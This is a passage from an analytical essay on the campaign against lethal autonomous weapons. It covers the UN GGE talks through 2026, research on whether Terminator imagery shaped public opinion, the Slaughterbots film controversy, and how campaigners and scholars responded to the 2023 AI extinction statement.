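The Campaign gave up its original demand, which treated any fully autonomous weapon as unacceptable and was easy to explain to the public. Its new demand allows that some autonomous weapons are lawful if people control them adequately, so campaigners have to argue over search times, target types and the size of the area. The Campaign still rejects all autonomous weapons that target people. In August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) described the GGE's draft as a starting point for negotiating an instrument, but its representative told delegates that the draft did not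 address anti-personnel systems and would be "a bare minimum" even if it became law.

In the same speech, the representative told the GGE that "we are not in a theoretical debate". Reports of autonomous weapons being used and tested on the battlefield were increasing, the representative said, and some concerned systems that "could detect and kill people autonomously". The representative also cited reports of civilian casualties. This answers the old charge of speculation, though with less evidence than earlier campaigns could offer. "Could" refers to a capability, as it did in Libya, and the speech gave no casualty figures or individual cases. Unlike a landmine survivor, someone wounded by a drone in Ukraine may never find out what kind of weapon it was, because only the attackers may know whether a pilot or a program chose the target.

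### The warning that states may be too late

By March 2026 the complaint about timing had reversed. In den Bosch told Le Poidevin that if states waited, "it almost gets to a stage where you're too late" and technology would overtake them. As chair, he needed wording that Russia and the United States could accept, so he had less reason than a campaigner to exaggerate the urgency, though a chair also wants delegates to finish. He also expected states to miss the UN Secretary-General's 2026 deadline for a binding treaty, and saw a risk that some would negotiate one elsewhere.

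If regulation was premature in 2017 and almost too late in 2026, the right time was somewhere in between. The governments that called for patience did not say in advance what would persuade them to stop waiting, such as a first confirmed attack or a certain number of armies with the weapon. Without such a test, they could keep their position whatever new evidence appeared. When reports of use arrived, Russia continued to call rules premature, and the United States said that the weapons had been around for decades.

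A defender of waiting can point out that the delay was useful. When states began to draft elements of an instrument in 2024, they had several years of experience from Libya and Ukraine to draw on. The text they agreed distinguishes a drone that attacks a target a human has chosen from one that chooses its own, a line that delegates in 2014 would have found harder to draw. But by 2026 armies depended on some of these weapons, and Le Poidevin noted that European countries had recently been leaving the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia. Governments that were abandoning an existing ban to strengthen their defence were unlikely to welcome a new one on drones that Ukraine was using to hold its front line.

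## Why campaigners avoided Terminator imagery, and where they did not

Long before campaigners had battlefield reports to cite, their critics said that so many people disliked autonomous weapons because they had watched too many films. In *The Terminator* (1984), a military computer network called Skynet becomes self-aware and tries to exterminate humanity, partly with robots that have metal skeletons and red eyes. Picture editors have used that robot to illustrate stories about the Geneva talks since the talks began. The image helps any government that wants to call the subject speculative, because readers know that the Terminator is fictional.

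In February 2013, two months before the Campaign's public launch, Greg McNeal wrote in *Forbes* that Human Rights Watch was using scare tactics to simplify a complex subject, and that the "killer robots meme" was central to its campaign. Keith Wagstaff of NBC News asked whether hysteria over a robot apocalypse might hold back technology that could save lives. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist who thinks machines might obey the laws of war better than soldiers, told the first Geneva meeting in May 2014 that the Campaign's position rested on "pathos" and "hype".

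The accusation is that campaigners spread the film imagery and that this imagery is why people oppose the weapons. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, has investigated both claims.

### Who brought the films into the debate

For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), Carpenter interviewed leading campaigners at length and observed them at their main events. Scholars had often asserted that popular culture shapes international policy but had seldom checked this by watching people make policy. Carpenter described much of what she saw and heard for a general audience in Good Authority's *The SkyNet factor* (2014).

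According to Carpenter's account, the films delayed the Campaign. Journalists were already using *Terminator* references in 2007 to report on military robots. When the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a network of scientists and philosophers founded in 2009, asked disarmament organisations for help, they turned it down because of the hype. They worried that people would take the issue for science fiction or accuse them of whipping up Hollywood fears. The Campaign launched six years after scientists had first raised the alarm. Article 36, the first non-governmental organisation to call for a ban, acknowledged in its earliest statement on the subject that some people might dismiss military robots as science fiction. If Carpenter is right, the charge of speculation was influencing campaigners before any government had made it in Geneva.

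The coverage of the May 2014 meeting justified the campaigners' worry. Seventeen lawyers, roboticists and ethicists gave presentations, and delegates from 87 countries commented and asked questions. *The Wall Street Journal* ran the headline "Judgment Day for Killer Robots" with a still from *RoboCop*, a film about a police officer rebuilt as a machine. Reuters chose a similar headline and a picture from *The Terminator*. A few outlets used Cylons, the robots that nearly wipe out humanity in the television series *Battlestar Galactica*, and Mashable warned that "the robopocalypse might be coming". In August, when Angela Kane, the UN's disarmament chief, said states should outlaw the weapons, the news ran with a stock picture of attacking Terminators.

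Carpenter heard no campaigner inside the meeting use RoboCop or the Terminator in an argument. She says that the speakers who mentioned science fiction were supporters of autonomous weapons who wanted to dismiss the Campaign's case as hype. Her evidence for this is thin, with only one clear example in Good Authority. Nils Melzer of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy began his slides with an image from *Terminator 2* and promised an "objective" view that would not demonise the weapons. Carpenter took this as veiled criticism of campaigners, and it may have been, but promising objectivity does not show that Melzer supported the weapons. The remarks she quotes from Arkin do not mention any film.

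Campaigners were less strict about avoiding science-fiction references outside the meeting room. The bibliography of *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* includes two pieces that Mary Wareham, the Campaign's coordinator, wrote in the months before the meeting. "Robocop Hits the Right Messages" appeared on the Campaign's website, and Human Rights Watch posted "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots" days before delegates met. Carpenter defends other writers close to the Campaign by pointing out that newspaper editors choose the headlines and pictures for opinion articles, often to the writers' dismay, but that defence is weaker for titles on campaigners' own websites.

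Some of the references were jokes. Carpenter, in *Friday Nerd Blegging*, suggests that silly allusions can ease the tension in an argument and remind people who disagree about grave matters that they belong to the same community. She adds that the media and independent bloggers did most of the science-fiction framing, rather than the Campaign's member organisations.

Carpenter was openly sympathetic to the Campaign, and campaigners are likely to tell interviewers the motives they would like to have had. But Solovyeva and Hynek, who think that science fiction damaged the Campaign, also hold the press mainly responsible. In *When stigmatization does not work* (2023), they found that the mass media had actively attached the film images to the weapons, while campaigners had repeatedly tried to dispel them. Because critics and sympathisers agree on this, the claim that campaigners introduced the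 Terminator imagery looks mostly wrong.

### Whether the films made people afraid

The charge that people oppose these weapons only because of a film also matters legally. Under the Martens Clause, a provision in the law of armed conflict, people still have the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no treaty covers a matter. Campaigners cite opinion polls as evidence of that conscience, including an Ipsos survey of December 2018 in which 61 per cent of respondents in 26 countries opposed the weapons. If the charge is true, the polls are poor evidence of public conscience.

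Carpenter tested this in 2013 with a YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans, which she described on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva. The opening question used dry military language about weapons for half of them and the phrase "lethal robots" for the other half. A later question used "autonomous weapons" for one half and "killer robots" for the other. The answers hardly differed. Nearly 40 per cent of the whole sample strongly opposed the weapons, and a majority supported a campaign to ban them, whether or not the question named the Campaign.

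Kevin Young and Carpenter examined this more closely in *Does Science Fiction Influence Political Fact?* (2018), which they summarised for Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which films and series they had seen from a list of popular titles, including several with killer robots. Half were asked before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, and the rest were asked afterwards.

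| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| "Killer robots" or "autonomous weapons" in the question | No significant difference |
| Film questions before or after the weapons questions | No significant difference in the whole sample |
| People who had seen many science-fiction films, compared with others | The heavy viewers were more opposed |
| Heavy viewers who answered the film questions first | More opposed still |

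Young and Carpenter call the effect among science-fiction fans strong, but fans are a small part of the population. Comparing fans with other people also gives weaker evidence than comparing the wordings. The researchers assigned the wordings at random, but they could not assign who had spent years watching films about robots, and whatever draws people to those films might also make them wary of the weapons. The extra opposition among fans who answered the film questions first is better evidence that films influence their views, because the researchers controlled the order of the questions.

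"No significant difference" leaves room for a small one. With 500 people in each half, and opinion split about evenly, the 95 per cent margin of error on the difference between the halves is:

1.96 × √(0.25/500 + 0.25/500) ≈ 0.062

The result would have counted as significant only if the label had shifted opinion by about six percentage points, so the survey would probably not have detected the effect of a name that frightened two or three people in every hundred. The 2013 and 2018 results are not independent tests, since the sample size and design suggest that Young and Carpenter reanalysed the 2013 survey with better statistics.

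The reasons people gave are more persuasive. Most opponents who explained their answer cited moral principles, such as the need for human judgement and accountability for mistakes, or feared that tyrants would misuse the machines. Few mentioned science fiction. openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter* adds that opposition was highest among highly educated people, well-informed people and members of the military. If films had misled the public, we would expect these groups to be less opposed than others, because they should be best able to tell real weapons from fictional ones.

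A survey of this kind cannot show what people would think if the films had never existed, because the Americans who read the words "autonomous weapons" had grown up with the same films as those who read "killer robots". Paul Scharre wondered whether anyone would fear these weapons if James Cameron had not made the *Terminator* films. ICDS (2018), an Estonian defence research institute, quotes the passage from his book. In her 2013 data, Carpenter found no significant difference between people who had seen *The Terminator* and people who had not, but someone can know all about the Terminator without having seen the film. She also argued that American fiction about robots that kill is varied, and that the puzzle is why people picked the robot uprising out of so many stories. She suspected that they were already uneasy about machines that kill.

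Other kinds of wording do change people's minds. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who had run his own survey experiments, replied to Carpenter in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) that support rose when a question presented the weapons as more necessary. A government could therefore probably reduce public opposition by persuading its citizens that an enemy was building such weapons. But this result also counts against the accusation, because people responded to a reason for having the weapons, while a scarier name made no measurable difference.

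### A friendly robot and a frightening name

Campaigners tried hard to avoid Terminator imagery. They could not know in 2013 that it would have so little effect on the public. The Campaign's mascot was a friendly, unarmed robot called David Wreckham, and its logo combined gears with the crosshairs of a gun sight. Carpenter reports that campaigners debated these choices carefully because they wanted to separate their cause from Hollywood. The robot also let them show that they had nothing against robotics. "We love robots," Wareham told her. "Just don't weaponize them." In March 2019 the Campaign invited photographers to the Brandenburg Gate in Berlin for a stunt with a robot and campaigners.

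They also explicitly rejected comparisons to the Terminator. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist and one of the Campaign's founders, said in one of its earliest statements that killer robots were not "self-willed 'Terminator'-style robots". Wareham said that the first press release had made the same point and that the Campaign kept repeating it. Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch also used the disclaimer "not Terminators".

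Yet the organisation making these disclaimers was called the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. It used the phrase "killer robots" in press releases because campaigners thought ordinary people would understand it. In reports for governments and military lawyers, it used "fully autonomous weapons" and discussed proportionality, distinction and human control.

Marc Garlasco, a veteran of earlier disarmament campaigns, explained the name to Carpenter by citing Tyrion Lannister, a character in *Game of Thrones* who advises people to wear an insult as armour. Garlasco reasoned that everyone would be thinking about science fiction even if campaigners didn't mention it, so it was better to raise the subject, drop it and go on to the real weapons. Other campaigners told Carpenter that the name was mainly for journalists, and it succeeded with them.

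A reader of Carpenter's 2013 post warned instead that comic-book language might make the issue easy to belittle. Carpenter answered that her survey had found little effect in either direction. But she had surveyed the public, and the people with most reason to belittle the issue were officials who opposed a treaty. Even if they didn't find the name silly themselves, they could suggest that others had taken their views from a film. Wareham blamed silly headlines on a press that had not "grown up on this issue yet", though a group called Stop Killer Robots could expect picture editors to look for images of killer robots.

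The Campaign's advice to its volunteers was looser than its leaders' practice. Hunt's *Campaigner's Kit* (2019) has chapters on law, lobbying and publicity, and the Campaign issued an expanded edition in February 2020 (Stop Killer Robots, *Campaigner's Kit*). In both editions, the chapter on social media recommends pictures, because posts with them do two to three times better, and does not mention Terminators. The 2020 edition's chapter on journalists does not mention them either. It suggests looking for conflict, or for a story that will make readers "react in shock". Its closest approach to a warning is the advice to check whether an outlet's coverage might damage the Campaign or confuse the issue. It also cautions that "impending doom" may intrigue people but will not inspire them to act, so campaigners should always include some hope and something to do.

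Other chapters are less restrained. Campaigners avoided stories of machines turning against their makers more consistently than they avoided frightening pictures of the future. Sharkey lists ten dangers for campaigners to cite, including weapons that recharge from solar panels and keep patrolling after a war has ended, creating a "continuous global battlefield". That is closer to the ruined future in *The Terminator* than to any weapon in service when he wrote it. But in Sharkey's account people leave the machines there, as they have left landmines, and the danger does not depend on the machines rebelling.

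### Whether science fiction cost the Campaign a ban

Solovyeva and Hynek think the fear itself did harm. Scholars of international relations use the term securitization for presenting an issue as a threat so grave that it justifies emergency measures. In Solovyeva and Hynek's view, campaigners took this too far by making the weapons seem more urgent than a debate among experts would have. They call this over-securitization and describe two ways it happened.

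Too many people spread the message, including scientists, company founders, officials, journalists and even schoolchildren, and each described the weapons a little differently. Some definitions required the machine to kill people, and some required artificial intelligence. In 2021 PAX, a Dutch peace group in the Campaign, said that killer robots did not yet exist. A year later Stop Autonomous Weapons, which supported the same cause, said that weapons able to select and kill people by themselves were "already here". Solovyeva and Hynek argue that such inconsistency helped states such as China and Russia, which told the GGE that nobody had agreed what the weapons were or shown that they existed.

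The other was what they call grafting, which means attaching a new concern to one that people already have. Campaigners had good legal reasons to attach autonomous weapons to the bans on landmines and blinding lasers. But the weapons also became attached to science fiction and to the fear that AI would turn against humanity. Christopher Ford, a senior American arms-control official, used this association in 2020 when he said that activists had built their message on "Skynet" imagery because it pressed emotional buttons, and asked who would not oppose killer robots of that kind. He added that the world was hardly on a slippery slope to Skynet. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley AI researcher, had asked journalists to stop using the Terminator with every article about autonomous weapons, and said he had "failed miserably".

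Ford's remark is good evidence that the imagery gave opponents an easy target, but much weaker evidence that it prevented a ban. Russia, the United States and Israel had other objections to a treaty, which they would have raised even if there had been no films about robots, and the consensus rule would still have let any one of them block it.

Solovyeva and Hynek also understate how long the earlier campaigns took. They say that the bans on landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers each took "much less than a decade", but the ban on blinding lasers took 22 years from Sweden's first proposal, or nine from the Red Cross conference of 1986. They also found no substantial change in the Campaign's message. That fairly describes its public demand, since its 2020 kit still called for a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons, but the treaty elements it had published in November 2019 already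 combined prohibitions with regulations.

Their advice was to use calmer language, aim for less, and seek whatever limited agreement the experts could reach. The GGE did something like this between 2024 and 2026, with a dry technical text that avoided both the Terminator and the word "ban". Russia and the United States still weakened it. Calmer language may have helped delegates agree on a description of the weapons, but the most powerful states remained unwilling to accept binding limits.

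The complaint about inconsistent definitions is the stronger part of the article, and it has little to do with films. Some campaigners said the weapons did not exist, while others said they were already here. Each group could be right under some definition, but they would still have sounded to an impatient diplomat as if they had not settled what they wanted to ban.

### The principle against treating weapons as people

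States also tried to keep Terminator imagery out of the talks. In 2019 they endorsed eleven guiding principles, one of which is that they should not anthropomorphise emerging technologies in the area of LAWS when drafting possible policy measures. To anthropomorphise a machine is to credit it with human qualities, such as intentions or a will of its own.

The principle was most immediately useful to governments that did not want a treaty. States that had complained of fears drawn from science fiction, as the United States did in 2017, could now answer those fears by citing an agreed text. The principle also weakened the campaigners' central message, that nobody should delegate life-and-death decisions to a machine. If a weapon only carries out instructions, an opponent can say that it makes no decisions, so nobody has delegated any to it.

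One of the Campaign's legal arguments is especially open to criticism because it relies on treating the weapon like a soldier. In the Stop Killer Robots kit of 2020, Bonnie Docherty and Matthew Griechen compare the operator of an autonomous weapon with a commander, and the weapon with a subordinate, because both act autonomously. The law holds commanders responsible for a subordinate's crime only if they knew or should have known about it and failed to prevent or punish it, so Docherty and Griechen conclude that an operator would usually escape liability for what the weapon did. But if the weapon is a tool, the person who released it is responsible in the same way as anyone who fires an unpredictable weapon. There may still be a gap in liability, because a prosecutor usually has to prove intent or recklessness and the operator may not have foreseen the attack, but the comparison with a subordinate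 makes that gap look wider.

The principle, if applied evenly, would also have counted against the other side. Supporters of the weapons often said that machines would not panic, seek revenge or commit rape, which praises them as if they were soldiers of good character. Campaigners answered in their kit that an army could program a machine to terrorise people, including through sexual violence. That answer is less anthropomorphic, because a machine without malice also has no conscience that might make it refuse an order. Britain's old definition, which required a machine to understand its commander's intent, would also have been hard to reconcile with the principle.

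Solovyeva and Hynek follow the principle themselves by putting "decides" and "selects" in quotation marks. They rely on a legal scholar's argument that a machine's behaviour originates in the minds of its developers. That is a fair warning against attributing malice to robots, but it can also make developers seem to control more than they do. Developers who write the software for a drone do not know which truck it will hit next year. Something in the machine determines the target at the time, whether or not diplomats call that a decision, and the Campaign's case depends only on no person having chosen it.

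Under the guiding principles, people remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons. In that context, the rule against anthropomorphism supports what campaigners wanted, because a tool cannot be held responsible, so a person must be. Opponents could cite the rule as a quick reply to talk of Skynet, but it gave them no reason to leave the weapons unregulated.

### "Slaughterbots"

On 12 November 2017, the day before the GGE's first session opened, the Future of Life Institute and Russell released *Slaughterbots*, a film of nearly eight minutes directed by Stewart Sugg. The Institute, which also works on existential risk from AI, belonged to the wider movement for a treaty. The Campaign showed the film at an event in Geneva during the session, and it soon had millions of views online.

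The film opens with a product launch, where an executive shows an audience a drone that fits in the palm of a hand. It carries a camera, face-recognition software and a few grams of explosive, and it flies to a dummy and blows a hole in its forehead. The executive explains that a large order of these drones could kill half a city, and jokes that it would be the bad half. In news reports that follow, drones have killed politicians from one party in the United States Capitol. Swarms then enter universities and kill students who had shared a political video, and nobody in the film can establish who sent the drones.

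Russell appears at the end and says that the film is "more than just speculation" and that it shows what would happen if people combined and miniaturised existing technologies. Two days before the release, Russia had complained in writing about the lack of working samples.

The film is a hard case because it technically follows the Campaign's rule. It contains no humanoid robot or rebellious computer, and the drones do what their owners want. But it is fiction made to frighten people, and it shows a weapon that nobody had built. Campaigners answered the accusation of scaremongering by saying that they argued from real military technology while others supplied the fantasy. That answer was harder to give after they had shown the film.

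Scharre attacked it in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* that December. He accepted that the separate components were real. What he rejected was the story, which in his view required four things to be true:

- governments would mass-produce tiny lethal drones to use as weapons of mass destruction
- there would be no effective defence against them
- governments would be unable to keep them away from terrorists
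- terrorists would be able to carry out large coordinated attacks

Scharre thought these assumptions ranged from questionable to fanciful. Armies were already working on ways to jam, shoot down and trap small drones, and he said even chicken wire would stop the ones in the film. He also doubted that a ban would help, since it would not prevent terrorists from building crude weapons.

Russell, Tegmark and two colleagues replied in the same magazine in January 2018. They said they had made the film because years of letters, briefings and academic debates had failed to get their point across. Senior defence officials still dismissed the risk by saying that their experts did not expect "the Skynet thing" to happen, and the film was meant to replace the familiar Terminator image with a different frightening one. Its makers were worried about small drones rather than Skynet. An autonomous weapon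 needs no individual supervision, they argued, so a handful of people could launch as many as they could afford. That would make the drones a weapon of mass destruction whatever their inventors had intended.

The war in Ukraine has since tested parts of this dispute. Ukraine and Russia each make small attack drones by the million, a scale that would have seemed extravagant in 2017. But they make them to use against each other's armies, and most still have a pilot. The film was right about the quantity and the low price, while Scharre has so far been right that governments would not buy such drones as weapons of mass destruction.

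Both were partly right about defences. Soldiers have hung nets over roads and welded cages onto tanks, which is Scharre's chicken wire on a larger scale, and jamming has brought down many drones. But nets can cover a town's main road and not everywhere its residents walk, autonomous guidance gets some drones through the jamming, and drones still cause a large share of the casualties on both sides.

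The film's most disturbing part, in which small drones chase individual civilians, has come closest to happening in Kherson. United Nations investigators concluded in 2025 that Russian forces had committed crimes against humanity there by attacking civilians with short-range drones. People steered those drones by video, which counts against any suggestion that human control is enough to protect civilians. But each pilot can usually fly only one attack drone at a time, which limits how many people a small unit can hunt. The film's makers feared that autonomous weapons would remove that limit, and their argument about scale has held up better than the plot.

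Terrorists and other armed groups do use drones, but no publicly documented attack by such a group resembles the film's attacks on the Capitol or the universities. The closest event in method was a state operation in June 2025, when Ukraine's security service hid 117 drones in lorries, drove them deep into Russia and launched them at bombers on several airfields. That operation needed a professional intelligence agency and many months of preparation. There is also no good public evidence of a palm-sized drone that can search a building for a particular person's face and kill that person without further instruction. The face recognition, the explosive and the small aircraft have all existed since at least 2017, but combining them in something so small, with enough battery life to search, is harder than the film suggests.

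Scharre also wondered whether a ban on autonomous weapons would cover the drones in the film, because they are so selective. This objection has become more awkward for the film's makers, because the GGE's description of September 2026 does not cover a weapon sent against a specific target or group of targets that the attackers have chosen themselves. Someone who loads a photograph of one senator into a drone has arguably made such a choice. The drones in the universities are more likely to be covered if software compiled the list of students from their online activity and nobody chose the names. If a person had approved each name, the massacre might fall outside the description, although existing law would still forbid it.

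## How campaigners came to call extinction warnings speculative

On 30 May 2023 some of the best-known AI researchers warned that AI could wipe out humanity, and a founder of the Campaign replied that there was no evidence for this. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) made public their one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

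The founder was Noel Sharkey, who had also helped set up the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. His reply appears in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI*, a collection of comments for journalists. He wrote that AI posed many dangers but that "there is no existential threat or any evidence for one", and that the risks came mostly from people believing the hype. He pointed to software for policing, job interviews and airport surveillance that researchers had found to be inaccurate and prejudiced against people of colour, women and disabled people. He said that looking for "risks that don't yet exist or might never exist" distracted from these problems. Governments in Geneva had said much the same about the weapons Sharkey wanted to ban.

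Some of Sharkey's claims are weaker than others. A lack of evidence for a threat does not show that there is no threat, and risks that "might never exist" may still come to exist. He did not say what evidence would have changed his mind. He commented as an emeritus professor at the University of Sheffield and did not mention autonomous weapons or the Campaign, so his reply is good evidence of one founder's view, but not of the Campaign's position.

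### What the Campaign said in its own name

The Campaign itself appears never to have published a reply to the extinction statement. Its closest comment was a sentence in a 2021 report, two years before the statement. Boyle's 2023 article for the news agency AFP, *Will AI really destroy humanity?*, quotes the Campaign as calling the Terminator a science fiction concept that was "unlikely to become a reality in the coming decades if ever at all".

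This prediction is firm but narrow. The Campaign had been telling journalists since its launch that the killer robots it opposed were not Terminators, and the sentence reads like another disclaimer. People who fear extinction do not usually expect armed robots with human bodies. Boyle describes, among other dangers, that somebody could use AI to design new viruses or toxins, and the Campaign's sentence does not cover that. AFP put the sentence in an article about extinction, so readers may have taken it for a verdict on the whole subject.

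The Campaign's later statements concern weapons and the people they harm:

- In October 2024 Stop Killer Robots (2024) told the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee that Israel's reported use of military AI in Gaza had reduced people to data points.
- Stop Killer Robots' *Ethical Considerations Statement to UNGA informal consultations on LAWS* (2025) recalled that people had seen autonomous weapons as "a future problem" when the Campaign began, and said that this was no longer so.
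- In October 2025 Stop Killer Robots (2025) described its work as countering "threats to humanity and human dignity".
- In February 2026 Stop Killer Robots (2026) cited documented harm in Gaza and Ukraine when it asked a summit on military AI in Spain for laws instead of guidelines.

The executive director made the same point about timing in the annual report for 2025, where Stop Killer Robots said that what had felt like a "distant dystopian future" was now a reality. The Campaign was answering the old charge of speculation, without needing to take a view on anyone else's predictions. In the phrase "threats to humanity", "humanity" seems to mean treating people as human beings rather than the survival of the species, since the same statement goes on to discuss human control, digital dehumanisation and automated harm.

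Campaigners had also long presented the technology as too crude to trust. Truthdig's *Campaign to Stop Killer Robots Warns U.N. of AI Threat*, which relays a report in *The Guardian*, describes how the Campaign brought experts to the United Nations to warn about "stupid AI". People who have learned to fear weapons because their software is stupid may find it odd to then hear that software could outwit everyone.

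### What member organisations said

The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), whose disarmament programme is called Reaching Critical Will, came closest to contradicting the extinction warnings. In *WILPF Inputs to the UN Secretary-General’s Report on Artificial Intelligence*, Acheson (2025) quoted the writer Dan McQuillan, who thought that AI in weapons was dangerous because it was "a bit crap", not because it was very powerful. The submission opposed all military use of AI, citing bias, loss of privacy, environmental damage and war profiteering.

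McQuillan's remark explains one danger but does not rule out the other. An unreliable targeting system can kill civilians today, and a far more capable system could still escape control later. Acheson also accepted that machine learning might one day "supersede any form of human control", which is close to what the signatories of the extinction statement feared.

Others in WILPF had used stronger language. Kurkoski (2023) wrote in *The Risks of Artificial Intelligent Weapons and the Need for Negotiations*, for WILPF's American section, that armed forces were putting AI into weapons, including nuclear ones, "even if it jeopardizes our very existence". Kurkoski was worried about nuclear war, which could also kill most of humanity but does not require a machine to pursue aims of its own.

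Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace research institute, is the clearest exception among the member organisations. Its *How will Canada respond to the AI revolution?*, from around autumn 2023, begins with two existential dangers, climate change and nuclear weapons, and says AI could soon become a third. It then asks for immediate attention to biased software in war zones and policing, and makes military AI the top priority for regulation. The institute evidently saw no conflict between mentioning an existential danger and asking governments to deal with present ones.

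Project Ploughshares' *Submission to the UNSG on Artificial intelligence in the military domain* does not mention extinction. It discusses targeting software such as Lavender, civilian technology that armies can adapt, and states that lack the expertise to take part in talks. It calls AI-powered warfare "no longer a theoretical risk". The omission is weak evidence of whether the institute had changed its view, since the Secretary-General had asked only about military AI.

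Human Rights Watch objected to killer robots on human rights grounds. In a report quoted by Common Dreams, it said that the weapons could frighten people out of protesting and would violate human dignity even if they never made a mistake. It could make this argument without accepting or rejecting the warnings of extinction.

The organisations said little about extinction, and they sometimes took the danger seriously. The charge of speculation came mainly from Sharkey and from people outside the Campaign who admired it.

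### Joy Buolamwini's praise for the Campaign

The most direct comparison came from Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist known for showing that commercial face-analysis software made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. In an October 2023 article in *MIT Technology Review*, she argued that governments worried about lethal AI could adopt the protections the Campaign had long proposed. She wrote that the Campaign dealt with potentially fatal uses of AI without making the "hyperbolic jump" to sentient systems that would destroy humankind.

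Buolamwini supported keeping AI out of weapons because it could kill people, and she thought it could do so without superintelligence. A false match could make someone a criminal suspect, and a self-driving car could fail to notice a pedestrian. She wrote that existing systems with demonstrated harms were more dangerous than hypothetical sentient ones "because they are real". She also said that prioritizing hypothetical harms diverted resources and legislators' attention from existing ones.

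The word "sentient" makes the warnings easier to dismiss than they should be. Sentience means having feelings or experiences, and a very capable system could have the wrong aims without feeling anything. Her comparison of dangers is also incomplete. There is good reason to act on a harm that has already happened, but a danger's seriousness also depends on how many people it could hurt and how likely it is to hurt them.

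Two days after the article appeared, Buolamwini's organisation, the Algorithmic Justice League, signed the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023), a statement by people and organisations attending the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The signatories asked governments to regulate well-established harms instead of "narrowly focusing" on the most advanced models. They said that enforcing laws now would help governments prepare for risks that might arise later, and they did not call those risks imaginary. One signatory was the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks. No group from the Campaign signed, but only those at the summit could.

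### Whether anyone had evidence

Nello Cristianini of the University of Bath, who also replied through the Science Media Centre, supported Sharkey's complaint about evidence. He pointed out that the extinction statement described no scenario in which eight billion people would die. Unemployment, misinformation and discrimination would not cause that, he wrote, and it was up to the signatories to be specific.

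The demand for a mechanism is fair, because without one regulators have nothing to regulate and nobody can check whether the danger is growing. But the signatories had kept the statement to one sentence so that people with different fears could agree on it. Its brevity does not show that they lacked arguments, and some of them had published long ones.

Martyn Thomas, an emeritus professor at Gresham College in London, put the burden of proof on those who doubted the danger. He asked readers to imagine a large number of superintelligent aliens with access to the internet. Unless someone could prove that the aliens could not find a way to eliminate humans, he thought it prudent to treat them as a threat. That standard is too loose, because people can rarely prove that a disaster is impossible, and it would oblige governments to prepare for almost anything. Tony Cohn of the University of Leeds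 did not think that AI with general human abilities was imminent, but he said the time to start planning for much more powerful systems was "certainly now", because international negotiations take so long. Campaigners had made the same argument about autonomous weapons.

### Whether the warnings took attention and money from other causes

The diversion argument starts from the limited time people have to read, legislate and give. A politician who spends an afternoon on extinction can't spend it on biased software or drones. Blake Richards and three colleagues argued in Noema in 2023 that talk of a rogue superintelligence could distract regulators and the public from more pressing risks, including military misuse of AI.

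But attention to one danger from AI can also increase attention to others. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested which effect was stronger. In three online experiments, they showed a total of 10,800 people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, stressed its immediate harms or stressed its benefits. People who read about catastrophe became more worried about it, but no less worried about immediate harms. Overall, respondents were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

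This is strong evidence against the idea that frightening headlines make the public forget about discrimination or job losses, but weaker evidence about governments and foundations. A survey respondent can worry more about every risk at once, whereas a ministry with ten officials has to choose which risks they work on. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, draws this distinction and treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulation as open questions. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can leave out documented harms.

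The actions of governments and donors in 2023 do not fit the distraction argument well. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued five months after the extinction statement, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as the most capable models. A few days later, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, finds the claim of distraction largely unsupported, because attention to immediate problems did not fall and in some cases grew. That attention may have grown faster without the talk of extinction, but there is no way to test this.

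Policymakers had also moved away from existential risk by the time of the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, according to *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), from the Washington research institute Brookings. Brookings still wanted researchers to deal with more urgent harms first, because their resources were limited.

The Geneva talks are a better test of what happened to the Campaign's own cause. The GGE failed to agree on conclusions in 2021, when few diplomats were discussing extinction, but it wrote and adopted its elements of an instrument between 2024 and 2026. The talks didn't slow after May 2023, which is evidence that warnings of extinction hadn't drawn governments away from autonomous weapons. The timing doesn't prove that the warnings helped, since the war in Ukraine was also making the weapons harder to ignore.

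*AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) makes a narrower complaint that is easier to defend. It argues that autonomous weapons receive less attention than superintelligence even though worrying about them requires fewer assumptions. One need only assume that armies will use software they are already buying, not that machines will become cleverer than people. That is a good reason to give the weapons more attention, whether or not concern about superintelligence took any away from them.

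### Whether the warnings served the companies

Several signatories of the extinction statement ran companies building the technology. Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, called the warnings a "distraction technique" in the same collection as Sharkey. In her view, they drew attention away from technology companies' decisions and towards imagined abilities of future machines, so that people would hold the AI responsible instead of its makers. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, said some chief executives did not want to face issues such as the erosion of democracy. Thomas, who took the danger seriously, still advised readers to watch for "anti-competitive special pleading", meaning calls for rules that large companies could afford and their smaller rivals could not.

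Companies did have something to gain, and some of their conduct gave critics reason to be suspicious. Project Ploughshares noted that lobbying by American companies, including OpenAI, had weakened the European Union's AI Act, and a firm that asks for regulation in public while working against it in private deserves some distrust. Buolamwini proposed testing companies' sincerity by whether they stopped releasing products they feared might end humanity.

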